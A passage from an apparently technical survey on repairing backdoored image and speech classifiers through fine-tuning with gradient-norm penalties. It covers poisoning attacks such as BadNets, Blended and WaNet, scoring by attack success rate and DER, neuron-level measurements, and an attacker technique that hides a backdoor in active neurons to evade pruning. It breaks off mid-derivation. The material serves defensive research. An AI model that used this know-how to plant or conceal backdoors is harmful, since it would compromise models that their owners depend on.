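# Removing neural network backdoors by fine-tuning with gradient-based regularisation

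## Backdoors, repair by fine-tuning and how a repair is scored

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor may read road signs as accurately as any other classifier but report a speed limit whenever a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. Only the attacker knows about the sticker, so the owner's tests on ordinary photographs are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

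An owner who suspects a backdoor in a network can discard the network or try to repair it. A natural repair is fine-tuning, which means training the finished network a little longer on clean data to try to remove the backdoor while keeping the useful behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor working, so several research groups have changed what fine-tuning optimises. They penalise or reshape the gradients, which guide each training step, because the neurons that carry a backdoor seem to differ from the others in gradient, weight size or sensitivity. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

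### Training a network, and poisoning it

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class; its answer is the class with the highest one. Between input and output lie layers of neurons. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the patch attack, write the work of one layer as

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the outputs of the previous layer, w_i the weights, b_i a set of constants and φ a fixed non-linear function. The output of a neuron is its activation. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, slides small filters of weights across the picture, and each filter produces one output channel. Papers on backdoor repair usually count one such channel, together with its weights, as one neuron. PreAct-ResNet18, the 18-layer network in many of their experiments, has 512 of them in its last convolutional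 layer.

Training is the search for good weights. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong. The common choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step against the gradient,

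w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t)

where η is the learning rate, and repeats this on batch after batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, and BadNets exploits that. The attacker picks some of the training images at random, stamps a small patch on each, changes their labels to a target label and then trains the network as usual. The poisoning rate is the fraction of the training data altered in this way. The weights that minimise the loss now classify ordinary images correctly but produce the target label when the patch is present.

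Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They ran the attack 90 times, once for every way of mislabelling one digit as another. Error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and at least 99.91% of triggered digits received the attacker's label. On American traffic signs they used triggers the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb, a flower), and the resulting networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. A network also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it on it as a speed limit.

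In this setting the user specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to encode the trigger detector in the weights rather than add a separate one. Gu and colleagues found traces of such a detector in one of the traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. Repair methods rely on the assumption that such neurons are distinct enough to find and change without damaging the rest of the network.

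### The other attacks

Later attacks used triggers that were harder to see or reconstruct. Seven of these attacks, along with BadNets, appear repeatedly in the tests of repair methods.

- Blended comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. It mixes a whole picture k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, faintly into the image x, giving αk + (1 − α)x.
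- SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, proposed, adds faint sinusoidal stripes, and only to images that already belong to the target class, so that every label stays correct.
- LF stands for low frequency. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that earlier triggers leave strong high-frequency traces in an image, and built a smooth trigger that does not.
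- SSBA uses a separate encoder network to hide a short string in each picture as invisible noise, so the trigger differs from image to image; Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, designed it.
- Trojan starts from a finished network. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, work backwards through the network to generate a trigger and then retrain the network to respond to it.
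- Input-aware has a generator that makes a new trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image fails on another. It comes from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.
- WaNet adds no pattern at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the picture slightly with a fixed, smooth warping field.

An attacker can carry out BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF and SSBA by tampering with the training data alone, but needs control of the training itself for Trojan, Input-aware and WaNet. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a shared code library and benchmark, divides the attacks this way, and several of the repair papers copy its default attack settings.

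The usual poisoning rate in those papers is 10%, which is far more than an attacker may need. Chen and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition network with 57 doctored photographs, all showing the same sunglasses, in a training set of around 600,000. CIFAR-10, the dataset of small pictures used in most of the comparisons, has ten equally large classes, so at a 10% rate SIG puts its stripes on every training image of the target class. Barni and colleagues had warned that a network trained on too many marked images would rely on the mark and fail to learn the real features of the class. That probably explains why one SIG model in the repair literature has a clean accuracy of only 84.48% before repair, while the other seven models in the same comparison have between 90% and 94%.

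### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this research is typically a customer. Nguyen and Tran describe companies that take pre-trained networks from third parties because training their own requires huge datasets, expensive hardware and days or weeks of computation. In their account, the attacker controls the whole training process and hands over the resulting network as it is. The customer can read and change every weight but did not observe the training.

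Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, describe the standard setting, in which the defender knows nothing about the poisoned data, including the trigger, but holds clean data equal to 5% of the dataset. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training. They call a trusted set of clean samples a standard assumption of the field. The assumption is generous, because the images must be free of poison and should come from the same distribution as the original training data, which may be hard to arrange for a customer who downloaded the model from a public repository.

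Retraining from scratch is difficult because it takes a lot of computation and clean data. In 2017, Gu and colleagues estimated that training a large convolutional network takes weeks on many processors. Getting the data is the harder problem. The customer may never have had the training set, and if the owner does have it, it still contains the poisoned images, so retraining on it would plant the backdoor again. The 2,500 clean images alone are too few to train a comparable network.

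The defender's clean images may be enough to adjust an existing network. Fine-tuning starts from the weights the defender received and continues gradient descent on the clean images alone. Zhu, Wei and colleagues did this for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01 in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Backdoors are difficult to remove this way because a weight that matters only when the trigger is present does not affect the clean loss, so its gradient is zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning barely moves the other weights because they already fit the clean images well.

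The BadNets experiments had given some evidence of this years earlier. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American signs and retrained only its final, fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the old trigger. The trigger reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network that had been trained without the backdoor and then retrained in the same way. This retraining was milder than fine-tuning every weight, because it left the convolutional layers unchanged.

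Two gradient-based repair methods matter most in this report. FT-SAM, from Zhu and colleagues, fine-tunes the network to have a low loss even at the worst nearby setting of the weights. TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense), from Lin and colleagues, first sets suspect weights to zero, then fine-tunes with an added penalty on the length of the gradient.

### Scoring a repair

A repair is scored on clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly, and ASR is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's target label. Zhu and colleagues leave out test images whose true class is already the target, because a perfectly accurate network would also assign them that label. A network without a backdoor can still have an ASR slightly above zero, because it misclassifies some images as the target.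 Only the experimenter has the trigger needed to compute ASR. A real defender can measure only clean accuracy, and has to choose settings and a stopping point without knowing whether the backdoor is still there.

To fold both numbers into one, Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

The falls in ASR and accuracy are each calculated as the value before repair minus the value after, with both values written as fractions. DER is 1 when ASR falls from 1 to 0 and accuracy does not fall, and 0 when accuracy falls from 1 to 0 and ASR does not fall.

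Lin and colleagues planted the Blended backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned. The network then had a clean accuracy of 93.47% and an ASR of 99.92%. TSBD reduced these to 91.61% and 2.61%. ASR fell by 0.9731 and accuracy by 0.0186, so the DER is (0.9731 − 0.0186 + 1)/2, or 0.977. Ordinary fine-tuning kept accuracy higher, at 92.78%, but left ASR at 96.11%, so its DER is (0.0381 − 0.0069 + 1)/2, or 0.516.

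A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 on this scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.516 is close to no success. Some other results from Lin and colleagues show how the formula behaves. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

| Defence and attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse on Blended | CIFAR-10 | 93.47 → 93.47 | 99.92 → 99.92 | 0.500 |
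| CLP on Input-aware | Tiny ImageNet | 57.45 → 57.75 | 98.85 → 99.58 | 0.500 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 90.67 → 93.12 | 98.26 → 1.72 | 0.983 |
| RNP on BadNets | Tiny ImageNet | 56.23 → 21.91 | 100.00 → 0.00 | 0.828 |

Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger before removing it, left the Blended model unchanged. CLP, which deletes suspect channels, made the Input-aware backdoor slightly stronger but got the same score, because the formula treats a rise in ASR as no change.

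DER gives no credit for rises in accuracy either. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Input-aware model's accuracy by 2.45 points, but its DER would have been the same without that gain. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that such rises rarely occur, but in Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, both ordinary fine-tuning and TSBD raised accuracy on three of the eight models. Training had lowered the SIG model's accuracy, and TSBD raised it by almost six points.

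A repair can get a high DER despite a large loss of accuracy, which matters when comparing averages. RNP, another method that deletes neurons, scored 0.828 even though it removed more than half of the network's accuracy along with the backdoor. The formula gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, and few owners would weigh them equally. The highest possible DER also depends on the attack. The WaNet model began with an ASR of 89.73%, so even a flawless repair could score no more than 0.949. TSBD's 0.944 on that model is therefore nearly perfect, although it looks worse than its 0.977 on Blended.

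A repaired model may stop giving a triggered image the target label but give it another wrong label instead, an error that neither ASR nor DER measures. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Across the defences they tested, the shortfall in robust accuracy increased with the number of classes, and was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet.

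## What measurements inside backdoored networks show

Clean accuracy and ASR measure only a network's outputs. They show that ordinary fine-tuning left the Blended backdoor almost intact, but not which weights carry it or why fine-tuning failed to change them. To find out, several groups have planted backdoors in networks and measured individual neurons. Their results on gradients seem to conflict. One paper argues that backdoor neurons have gradients close to zero on clean data, while another finds that they have the largest gradients of all. Each paper uses its result to justify a repair method, so it matters which result is right, or whether both can be.

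### Ways of labelling a neuron

The most direct way to learn what a neuron does is to remove it and see what gets worse. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, set all the weights of one neuron to zero and measure how much the loss rises. They do this once with clean images and their correct labels, which gives the clean loss change (CLC), and once with triggered images and the attacker's labels, which gives the backdoor loss change (BLC). For neuron k,

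CLC(k) = L_clean(θ with θ_k = 0) − L_clean(θ)

BLC(k) = L_trig(θ with θ_k = 0) − L_trig(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights of the network and θ_k for those of neuron k. L_trig is low while the backdoor works, so a positive BLC means that the backdoor works less well without the neuron. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the clean loss from 0.10 to 0.12 and the loss on triggered images from 0.01 to 0.90. Its CLC is 0.02 and its BLC is 0.89, so the neuron helps a little with ordinary images and a great deal with the backdoor.

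Neurons fall into four types according to the signs of these two numbers. A clean neuron has a positive CLC and a negative BLC, and a backdoored neuron has the reverse. A hybrid neuron has two positive values because it serves both tasks, while a redundant neuron serves neither task.

Li and colleagues plotted both values for shallow and deep layers of ResNet18 networks under six attacks, and found many hybrid neurons, which contributed to both clean accuracy and the backdoor. They point out that a neuron in the sense used here contains many weights (4,608 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18), and they assume that some serve the clean task and the rest serve the backdoor.

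Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the scheme to networks that recognise spoken commands and set the boundaries between neuron types at exactly zero. This makes the classification fragile, because a neuron that helps the backdoor counts as hybrid if its CLC is 0.0001 and as backdoored if it is −0.0001. A different set of test recordings might swap two such neurons. Li and colleagues had suggested thresholds instead, so that a neuron must have a noticeable effect before it counts. Thresholds do not fix another weakness of removing neurons one at a time. If two neurons each carry enough of the trigger's signal alone, removing either one changes little, so both look redundant.

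A different approach is to watch how a neuron reacts to the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), passed the same test images through a BadNets model with and without the trigger, and defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) of neuron k as

TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖₂

where F_k(x) is the neuron's output for image x and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added. TAC records whether the neuron reacts to the trigger, and BLC records whether the backdoor depends on the neuron. These can differ, since later layers may give almost no weight to a neuron that reacts strongly.

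Lin and colleagues wanted a measure that a defender could compute without the trigger. They use clean unlearning, which runs training in reverse: each step moves the weights so as to raise the loss on clean images, and the process stops when clean accuracy has fallen to 10%, the chance level for ten classes. The neuron weight change (NWC) adds up how far the neuron's weights have moved by then,

NWC_k = Σ_i |θ_k,i (after) − θ_k,i (before)|

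where i runs over the weights of neuron k.

| Measure | What it records | Needs the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| CLC | Rise in clean loss when the neuron is zero | No |
| BLC | Rise in loss on triggered inputs when the neuron is zero | Yes |
| TAC | Change in the neuron's output when the trigger appears | Yes |
| NWC | Movement of the neuron's weights during clean unlearning | No |
| Weight norm | Length of the vector of the neuron's weights | No |
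| Gradient norm | Length of the vector of loss derivatives for those weights | No |

In practice, a defender cannot compute BLC or TAC. Researchers use them as a reference when looking for a quantity that can be computed from clean data alone and identifies the same neurons.

### Neurons that are silent on clean data

The earliest measurements were of neuron activations. Many of these networks use ReLU, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, leaving the neuron dormant. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in a traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reported the same in a face-recognition network triggered by a pair of sunglasses and in a spoken-digit recognition network triggered by added noise.

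They then tested whether the backdoors depended on such neurons. They removed neurons one at a time from the last convolutional layer of the face, speech and traffic-sign networks, starting with those that had the lowest average activation on clean data. At first nothing changed, because these neurons responded to neither clean nor backdoored inputs. The ASR then dropped sharply when between 68% and 82% of the layer was gone, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. Further removals reduced clean accuracy as well. Stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4% reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

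This is better evidence than a correlation because Liu and colleagues pruned the neurons and saw the backdoor fail. It shows that much of each backdoor ran through neurons that were barely active on clean inputs. The 35% attack success that remained for traffic signs suggests that part of that backdoor used more active neurons. However, any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, so damage from the pruning itself may have raised the figure.

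An attacker can, however, place a whole backdoor on neurons that clean inputs also use. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, in which the attacker trains a clean network, removes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones and then puts the dormant neurons back as decoys. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, clean and triggered inputs then activated the same neurons, which made up between 3% and 15% of the last convolutional layer. When Liu and colleagues pruned the face network, its clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working.

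### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves backdoors in place

If a neuron is dormant on clean data, fine-tuning on clean data cannot change it. Write the neuron's output as h = φ(w·x + b), where x is its input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for its weights is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · φ′(w·x + b) · x

For ReLU, the slope φ′ is zero whenever the neuron is dormant, so the whole product is zero. A neuron that is dormant on every clean image therefore has exactly zero gradient over the clean dataset. The weights that carry its output h to the next layer also have zero gradient, because h is a factor in that gradient and is zero on every clean image.

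Liu and colleagues gave the same explanation in words, describing the gradients of dormant neurons as "close to 0". They based this on how gradient descent works and did not measure the gradients.

Many training set-ups also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. It is too weak to make much difference here. With 2,500 clean images in batches of 256, 100 epochs take about 1,000 steps. Over those steps, weight decay would shrink a dormant neuron's weights by about half a percent, assuming plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a typical decay coefficient of 0.0005.

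Neurons that do fire on clean images have non-zero gradients, but these are small because the network already fits those images well. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit (its score before softmax) is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. When p is 0.99, this gradient is only −0.01, and the gradients it propagates back to earlier layers are correspondingly small.

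Zhu and colleagues tested this on a PreAct-ResNet18 with the Blended backdoor, trained separately from the one that Lin and colleagues used. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on the clean 5% of CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%, and ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The weight norms of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer changed slightly. When they projected the network's internal features onto a plane, the triggered images still formed a tight, separate cluster.

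The preprint of the same work also reports the gradient norm of each of the 512 neurons, sorted by TAC, for a mini-batch of 256 clean images during fine-tuning. All the norms were very small, and those of high-TAC neurons did not differ noticeably from the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning thus changed every neuron's weights only a little, and changed those of the backdoor neurons no more than the others.

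This explains why fine-tuning fails on Blended, but not why it sometimes works. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets from 93.79% to 1.70% and that of WaNet from 98.90% to 1.26%. Yet weight norms changed only slightly after fine-tuning under all ten attacks they plotted, including BadNets and WaNet. (The norm plots come from models with 5% poisoning, and the ASR figures from models with 10%.) Small changes in norm therefore cannot explain why fine-tuning fails on some attacks and succeeds on others. A norm measures only the length of a weight vector, and the vector can change direction while its length stays the same.

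The results of Liu and colleagues raise a similar problem. Fine-tuning alone had these effects on their networks, first with an ordinary attack and then with the attack that avoids dormant neurons:

| Network | Ordinary attack: ASR before → after (%) | Attack on active neurons: ASR before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100.0 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 0.0 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 → 43.5 | 78.0 → 52.0 |
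| Traffic signs | 99.1 → 92.1 | 89.9 → 41.9 |

Fine-tuning eliminated the backdoor in the face network, which had clearly visible dormant neurons that responded to the sunglasses. Dormancy therefore does not protect a backdoor completely. If dormancy offered protection, fine-tuning should work better when the backdoor uses active neurons. It did for traffic signs, but it worked slightly worse for spoken digits.

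One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes earlier layers, so the trigger no longer produces the signal that the dormant neurons respond to. None of these papers tests this. Zero gradients still explain why particular weights do not change, but they do not predict which backdoors will survive.

### Large weights

Since gradients on clean data did not reveal the backdoor neurons, Zhu and colleagues looked at the weights. Under all ten attacks, they found that a neuron's TAC correlated strongly with its weight norm in the last convolutional layer. They suggest that large weights let the trigger's features override those of the real object. The norms differ modestly, with most of those plotted lying between about 0.2 and 0.4.

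Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because weight decay keeps shrinking weights that the network does not need during training. In a clean network, a neuron's norm therefore roughly reflects its importance for clean images. A backdoored or hybrid neuron has additional weights that serve only the trigger, so its norm is larger than expected for its CLC. In their plots, most backdoored neurons did have larger norms than clean neurons with the same CLC. This does not mean that backdoored neurons have the largest norms in the layer, since clean neurons that are important for clean images can also have large norms.

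Li and colleagues name several exceptions to this pattern. The more advanced attacks DFST and LIRA may produce backdoor neurons with small norms that are hard to tell from redundant ones. The link between norm and importance is also less clear in networks trained with little regularisation or not trained to convergence. At poisoning rates of 1% or less, backdoor neurons are hard to distinguish from clean ones. An attacker who controls the training can choose the weight decay, the length of training and the poisoning rate, so a defender cannot count on backdoor neurons having large norms.

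Where large weight norms indicate which neurons carry the backdoor, a repair can target those norms. FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues built on this finding, lowered weight norms overall, with the largest reductions in neurons with high TAC. After the repair, the norms also varied less between neurons.

### What clean unlearning reveals

The NWC measure comes from comparing two kinds of unlearning. Lin and colleagues ran clean unlearning, which removes a network's ability to classify clean images, on networks backdoored with BadNets, Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet. They then ran poison unlearning on the same networks, which raises the loss on triggered images until the backdoor stops working. In the last convolutional layer, how much each neuron's weights changed during clean unlearning correlated strongly and positively with how much they changed during poison unlearning.

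Lin and colleagues examined activations to find out why destroying a network's ordinary task also disturbs the neurons behind a hidden one. The neurons' responses to triggered images rose during clean unlearning and fell during poison unlearning, while responses to clean images changed little in either case. They conclude that neurons with a strong response to the trigger are easy to modify, and that amplifying them suppresses the features the network needs for clean images. Strengthening the backdoor is a quick way to raise the clean loss because the backdoor already produces a wrong answer.

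*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) gives a similar account and supports it with measurements from a network's classifier layer. After clean unlearning, two neurons in that layer had weight changes of 23.20 and 12.43, far above an outlier threshold of 3.5. But a classifier layer normally has one neuron for each class, so these outliers may show which classes the unlearned network favours rather than where it detects the trigger.

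Clean unlearning follows gradients computed on clean images, as fine-tuning does, but in the opposite direction. By the chain rule, it cannot move a neuron that is dormant on all of those images unless changes in earlier layers first make it fire. The neurons that NWC finds must therefore be at least partly active on clean data, an inference that does not appear in any of these papers. Other results from Lin and colleagues fit this inference. Clean activations tended to be larger in neurons with a higher NWC. When they zeroed high-NWC neurons in the Blended network until its ASR was almost zero, clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 76.13%, so many of those neurons were evidently hybrid.

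Lin and colleagues tested how well NWC finds backdoor neurons by selecting the same percentage of neurons by NWC and by TAC and counting the overlap. NWC beat the rankings from four other defences at every percentage, but the overlap was far from complete. The best overlap in their plot, which goes up to 60% of the neurons, is only around 70%, while a random selection of 60% would on average contain 60% of the neurons with the highest TAC. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also concludes that methods based on clean unlearning find high-TAC neurons only to a limited extent. It proposes approximating TAC by searching for the smallest internal change that makes the network assign any clean input to one chosen class.

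NWC probably works less well when the attacker poisons less data. TSBD, a repair method that relies on NWC, was less effective at a 1% poisoning rate than at 5% or 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the weight changes of backdoor neurons are less obvious at the lower rate, but they did not measure this separately.

Lin and colleagues made a second observation during unlearning, which led to the gradient-norm penalty in their repair. They ran one epoch of clean unlearning on a clean network and a backdoored network of the same design, and averaged the gradient norm of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The norms were larger in the backdoored network. They describe its neurons as "more active", but they use the phrase for more than one quantity, and these quantities need not rise and fall together. The published paper defines it as a larger gradient norm, whereas the preprint defines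 it as a larger change in gradient norm. In both versions, they also support the description with activations, which peaked at 1.7053 in the backdoored network and 0.5676 in the clean one.

The comparison also does not show what caused the difference. The backdoored network was trained on a dataset in which 10% of the images were altered, most of them with wrong labels. Its larger gradients could come from the backdoor or from the harder training task. A third network, trained on the same number of altered images but with random labels and no consistent trigger, would help separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not include one.

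### How gradients can be both near zero and the largest

Zhou and colleagues compared neurons within the same network, using ResNet models trained on spoken commands. Each model had one of two backdoors: Audio BadNets, which adds a white block to the spectrogram, or JingleBack. They labelled the neurons by CLC and BLC and computed their gradients for 50 clean recordings. For most of the recordings, clean neurons had the smallest gradients, and backdoored and hybrid neurons had larger ones. This appears to contradict both the zero gradients that Liu and colleagues argued for and the uniformly small ones that Zhu and colleagues measured.

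| Study | Neurons compared | When | Gradients on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Dormant neurons and others in one network | After training | Near zero in dormant neurons (argued, not measured) |
| Zhu and colleagues | High-TAC and low-TAC neurons in one network | Start of ordinary fine-tuning | Very small in all, no clear difference |
| Lin and colleagues | The same layer in a backdoored and a clean network | One epoch of clean unlearning | Larger in the backdoored network |
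| Zhou and colleagues | Clean, backdoored, hybrid and redundant neurons in one network | Before repair | Larger in backdoored and hybrid neurons for most recordings |

The studies conflict largely because they describe different neurons. Removing a neuron that is dormant on every clean input changes nothing on those inputs, so its CLC is zero. Zhou and colleagues call a neuron backdoored only if its CLC is negative, meaning that clean loss falls when they remove it. Such a neuron must fire on at least some clean recordings. The silent neurons that Liu and colleagues described are therefore on the boundary between the types and don't count as backdoored. Hybrid neurons fire on clean inputs by definition, since they contribute to clean accuracy.

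An approximation that Li and colleagues use in their own method makes the same point in terms of gradients. For small changes,

CLC(k) ≈ −∇_k L_clean · θ_k

where ∇_k L_clean is the clean gradient for the weights of neuron k. To this approximation, a neuron with a zero gradient has a CLC of zero. Setting a whole neuron to zero is a large change, so the formula is rough, but it shows that sorting neurons by CLC already excludes many of those with no gradient.

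This explains why the gradients in the speech networks were not zero, but not why they were larger in backdoored neurons than in clean ones. The way a backdoored network is trained suggests a reason, although none of these papers tests it. Training on poisoned data minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned examples. If the poisoning rate is ρ, then at the end of training, and leaving weight decay aside,

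(1 − ρ) ∇L_clean + ρ ∇L_poison ≈ 0

The clean and poison gradients cancel each other, but neither has to be zero. A neuron that serves only the clean task has almost no poison gradient, so its clean gradient must also be close to zero. If the two tasks push a neuron in opposite directions, its clean gradient can remain nonzero. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it would be one ninth as large as the opposing poison gradient.

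The size of the gradients also depends on when they are measured. Lin and colleagues measured them during unlearning, as the network was pushed away from its trained state. As the probability p of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.1, the output gradient p − 1 goes from −0.01 to −0.9, a ninety-fold increase in size. Gradients that are tiny at the start of fine-tuning can therefore be large during unlearning, in the same network and on the same images.

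Zhu and colleagues saw a related effect in a single layer. When they computed gradients the way FT-SAM does, after shifting the weights in the direction that raises the loss, the gradient norms became much larger and correlated with TAC. The same layer showed no such pattern at the unshifted weights. The method partly builds in this correlation, because it shifts large weights further and the high-TAC neurons have larger weights. The result still shows that measurements at the trained weights can miss differences that appear after a small shift.

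Averaging over examples may explain the rest. Zhou and colleagues report gradients for individual recordings, while Zhu and colleagues report the gradient of a whole batch, which training uses to update the weights. Suppose one example gives a weight a gradient of +3 and another gives it −3. The average size is 3, but the batch gradient is zero and the weight does not move. The norm of an average is never greater than the average of the norms, and in a network that has finished training it can be far smaller.

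Cancellation of this kind would also explain why ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR of Audio BadNets at 99.38% in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. If backdoored neurons have the largest gradients on clean recordings, ordinary fine-tuning should change them the most. Either the gradients largely cancel over a batch, or they move the neurons in directions that do not weaken the backdoor. Telling which is right would require both kinds of gradient from the same network, along with the direction of the weight changes, and none of the four studies reports them.

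The findings appear compatible, though this is an inference from how the studies differ. Gradients are zero in neurons that are silent on clean data, small for a whole batch at the end of training, and possibly larger in hybrid neurons on single examples or once the weights move from their trained values. The direct effect of a gradient penalty is limited, because a neuron that is fully dormant on clean data contributes nothing to the clean gradient norm.

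### How widely the findings apply

Almost all of these measurements come from the end of the network. Liu, Zhu, Lin and their respective colleagues examined the last convolutional layer, and Zhou and colleagues sorted neurons from the last two. Li and colleagues, who also plotted shallow layers, note that backdoor neurons exist throughout the network and that some hybrid neurons near the input may be critical for clean accuracy. A whole-network gradient includes all those layers, but the studies that measured gradients report little about the earlier ones.

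The measurements also cover a narrow range of attacks. Zhu and colleagues checked weight norms under ten attacks, but their preprint describes the gradient measurement only for the Blended attack. Lin and colleagues illustrate their two observations with four attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, and report no error bars or significance tests. The gradient comparison between neuron types covers two audio attacks against one architecture.

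*PBP* (2024) extends the activation measurements to malware classifiers, which decide whether a program is harmful. Adding the trigger to malware samples generally shifted the activations of backdoor neurons here too. Some shift is expected, because these neurons were selected for their part in the backdoor. The result confirms that a trigger acts through identifiable neurons but gives no information about their gradients.

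After fine-tuning a speech network with a gradient penalty, Zhou and colleagues plotted CLC and BLC again and found fewer backdoored and hybrid neurons and more redundant ones. They take this as proof that the repair works by reducing the number of backdoor neurons. But BLC measures how much a neuron helps to produce the attacker's label, so neurons are unlikely to score highly in a network that rarely produces that label. The new plot may therefore mostly reflect the fall in attack success rate (ASR). A neuron classed as redundant after the repair could still have most of the weights that once detected the trigger.

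## Derivation and limits of the gradient-norm penalty

The two groups that found large gradients in backdoored networks drew the same conclusion: fine-tuning should keep the gradient short. Zhou and colleagues call their repair Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning (GN-FT). Lin and colleagues use the same penalty in the second stage of TSBD, after they have set suspect weights to zero. Both methods minimise

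L_pen(θ) = L(θ) + λ‖∇L(θ)‖

on the defender's clean data. L is the cross-entropy loss, ‖∇L(θ)‖ is the gradient norm over all the weights of the network, and the constant λ sets how heavily that norm counts.

The formula comes from work on ordinary image classifiers. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, added the penalty while training networks from scratch to reduce their errors on new images. Where the gradient is small, the loss changes little as the weights move. The researchers therefore expected the penalty to lead training towards flat minima, regions where the loss stays low over a wide range of weights. Earlier research had linked flat minima to better performance on new data. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut a WideResNet's test error from 3.53% to 2.52%.

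### From the penalty to a training step

Gradient descent on L_pen needs the derivative of a gradient's length. Write g for ∇L(θ), with one entry g_i per weight, so that ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of all the g_i². By the chain rule,

∂‖g‖/∂θ_j = (1/‖g‖) Σ_i g_i · ∂g_i/∂θ_j

The factor ∂g_i/∂θ_j is a second derivative of the loss: how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, H, and its diagonal entries are the curvatures of the loss along the individual weights. In vector form, the gradient of the penalised loss is

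∇L_pen = g + λHu, where u = g/‖g‖

The vector u has length 1 and points in the direction of the gradient. The penalty therefore adds the product of the Hessian and u to the ordinary gradient.

A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian H has more than 10¹⁴ entries, too many to compute at every step. Zhao and colleagues and both repair papers give this as their reason for using an approximation. However, double backpropagation can compute Hu exactly without building H, by differentiating through the gradient calculation itself. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ordinary gradient takes about three matrix multiplications per layer, the approximation takes six and double backpropagation takes nine. On ResNets, the approximation was more than twice as fast as double backpropagation.

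The approximation is a finite difference. Moving the weights a short distance r along u changes the gradient to

∇L(θ + ru) = g + rHu + terms of order r²

and therefore

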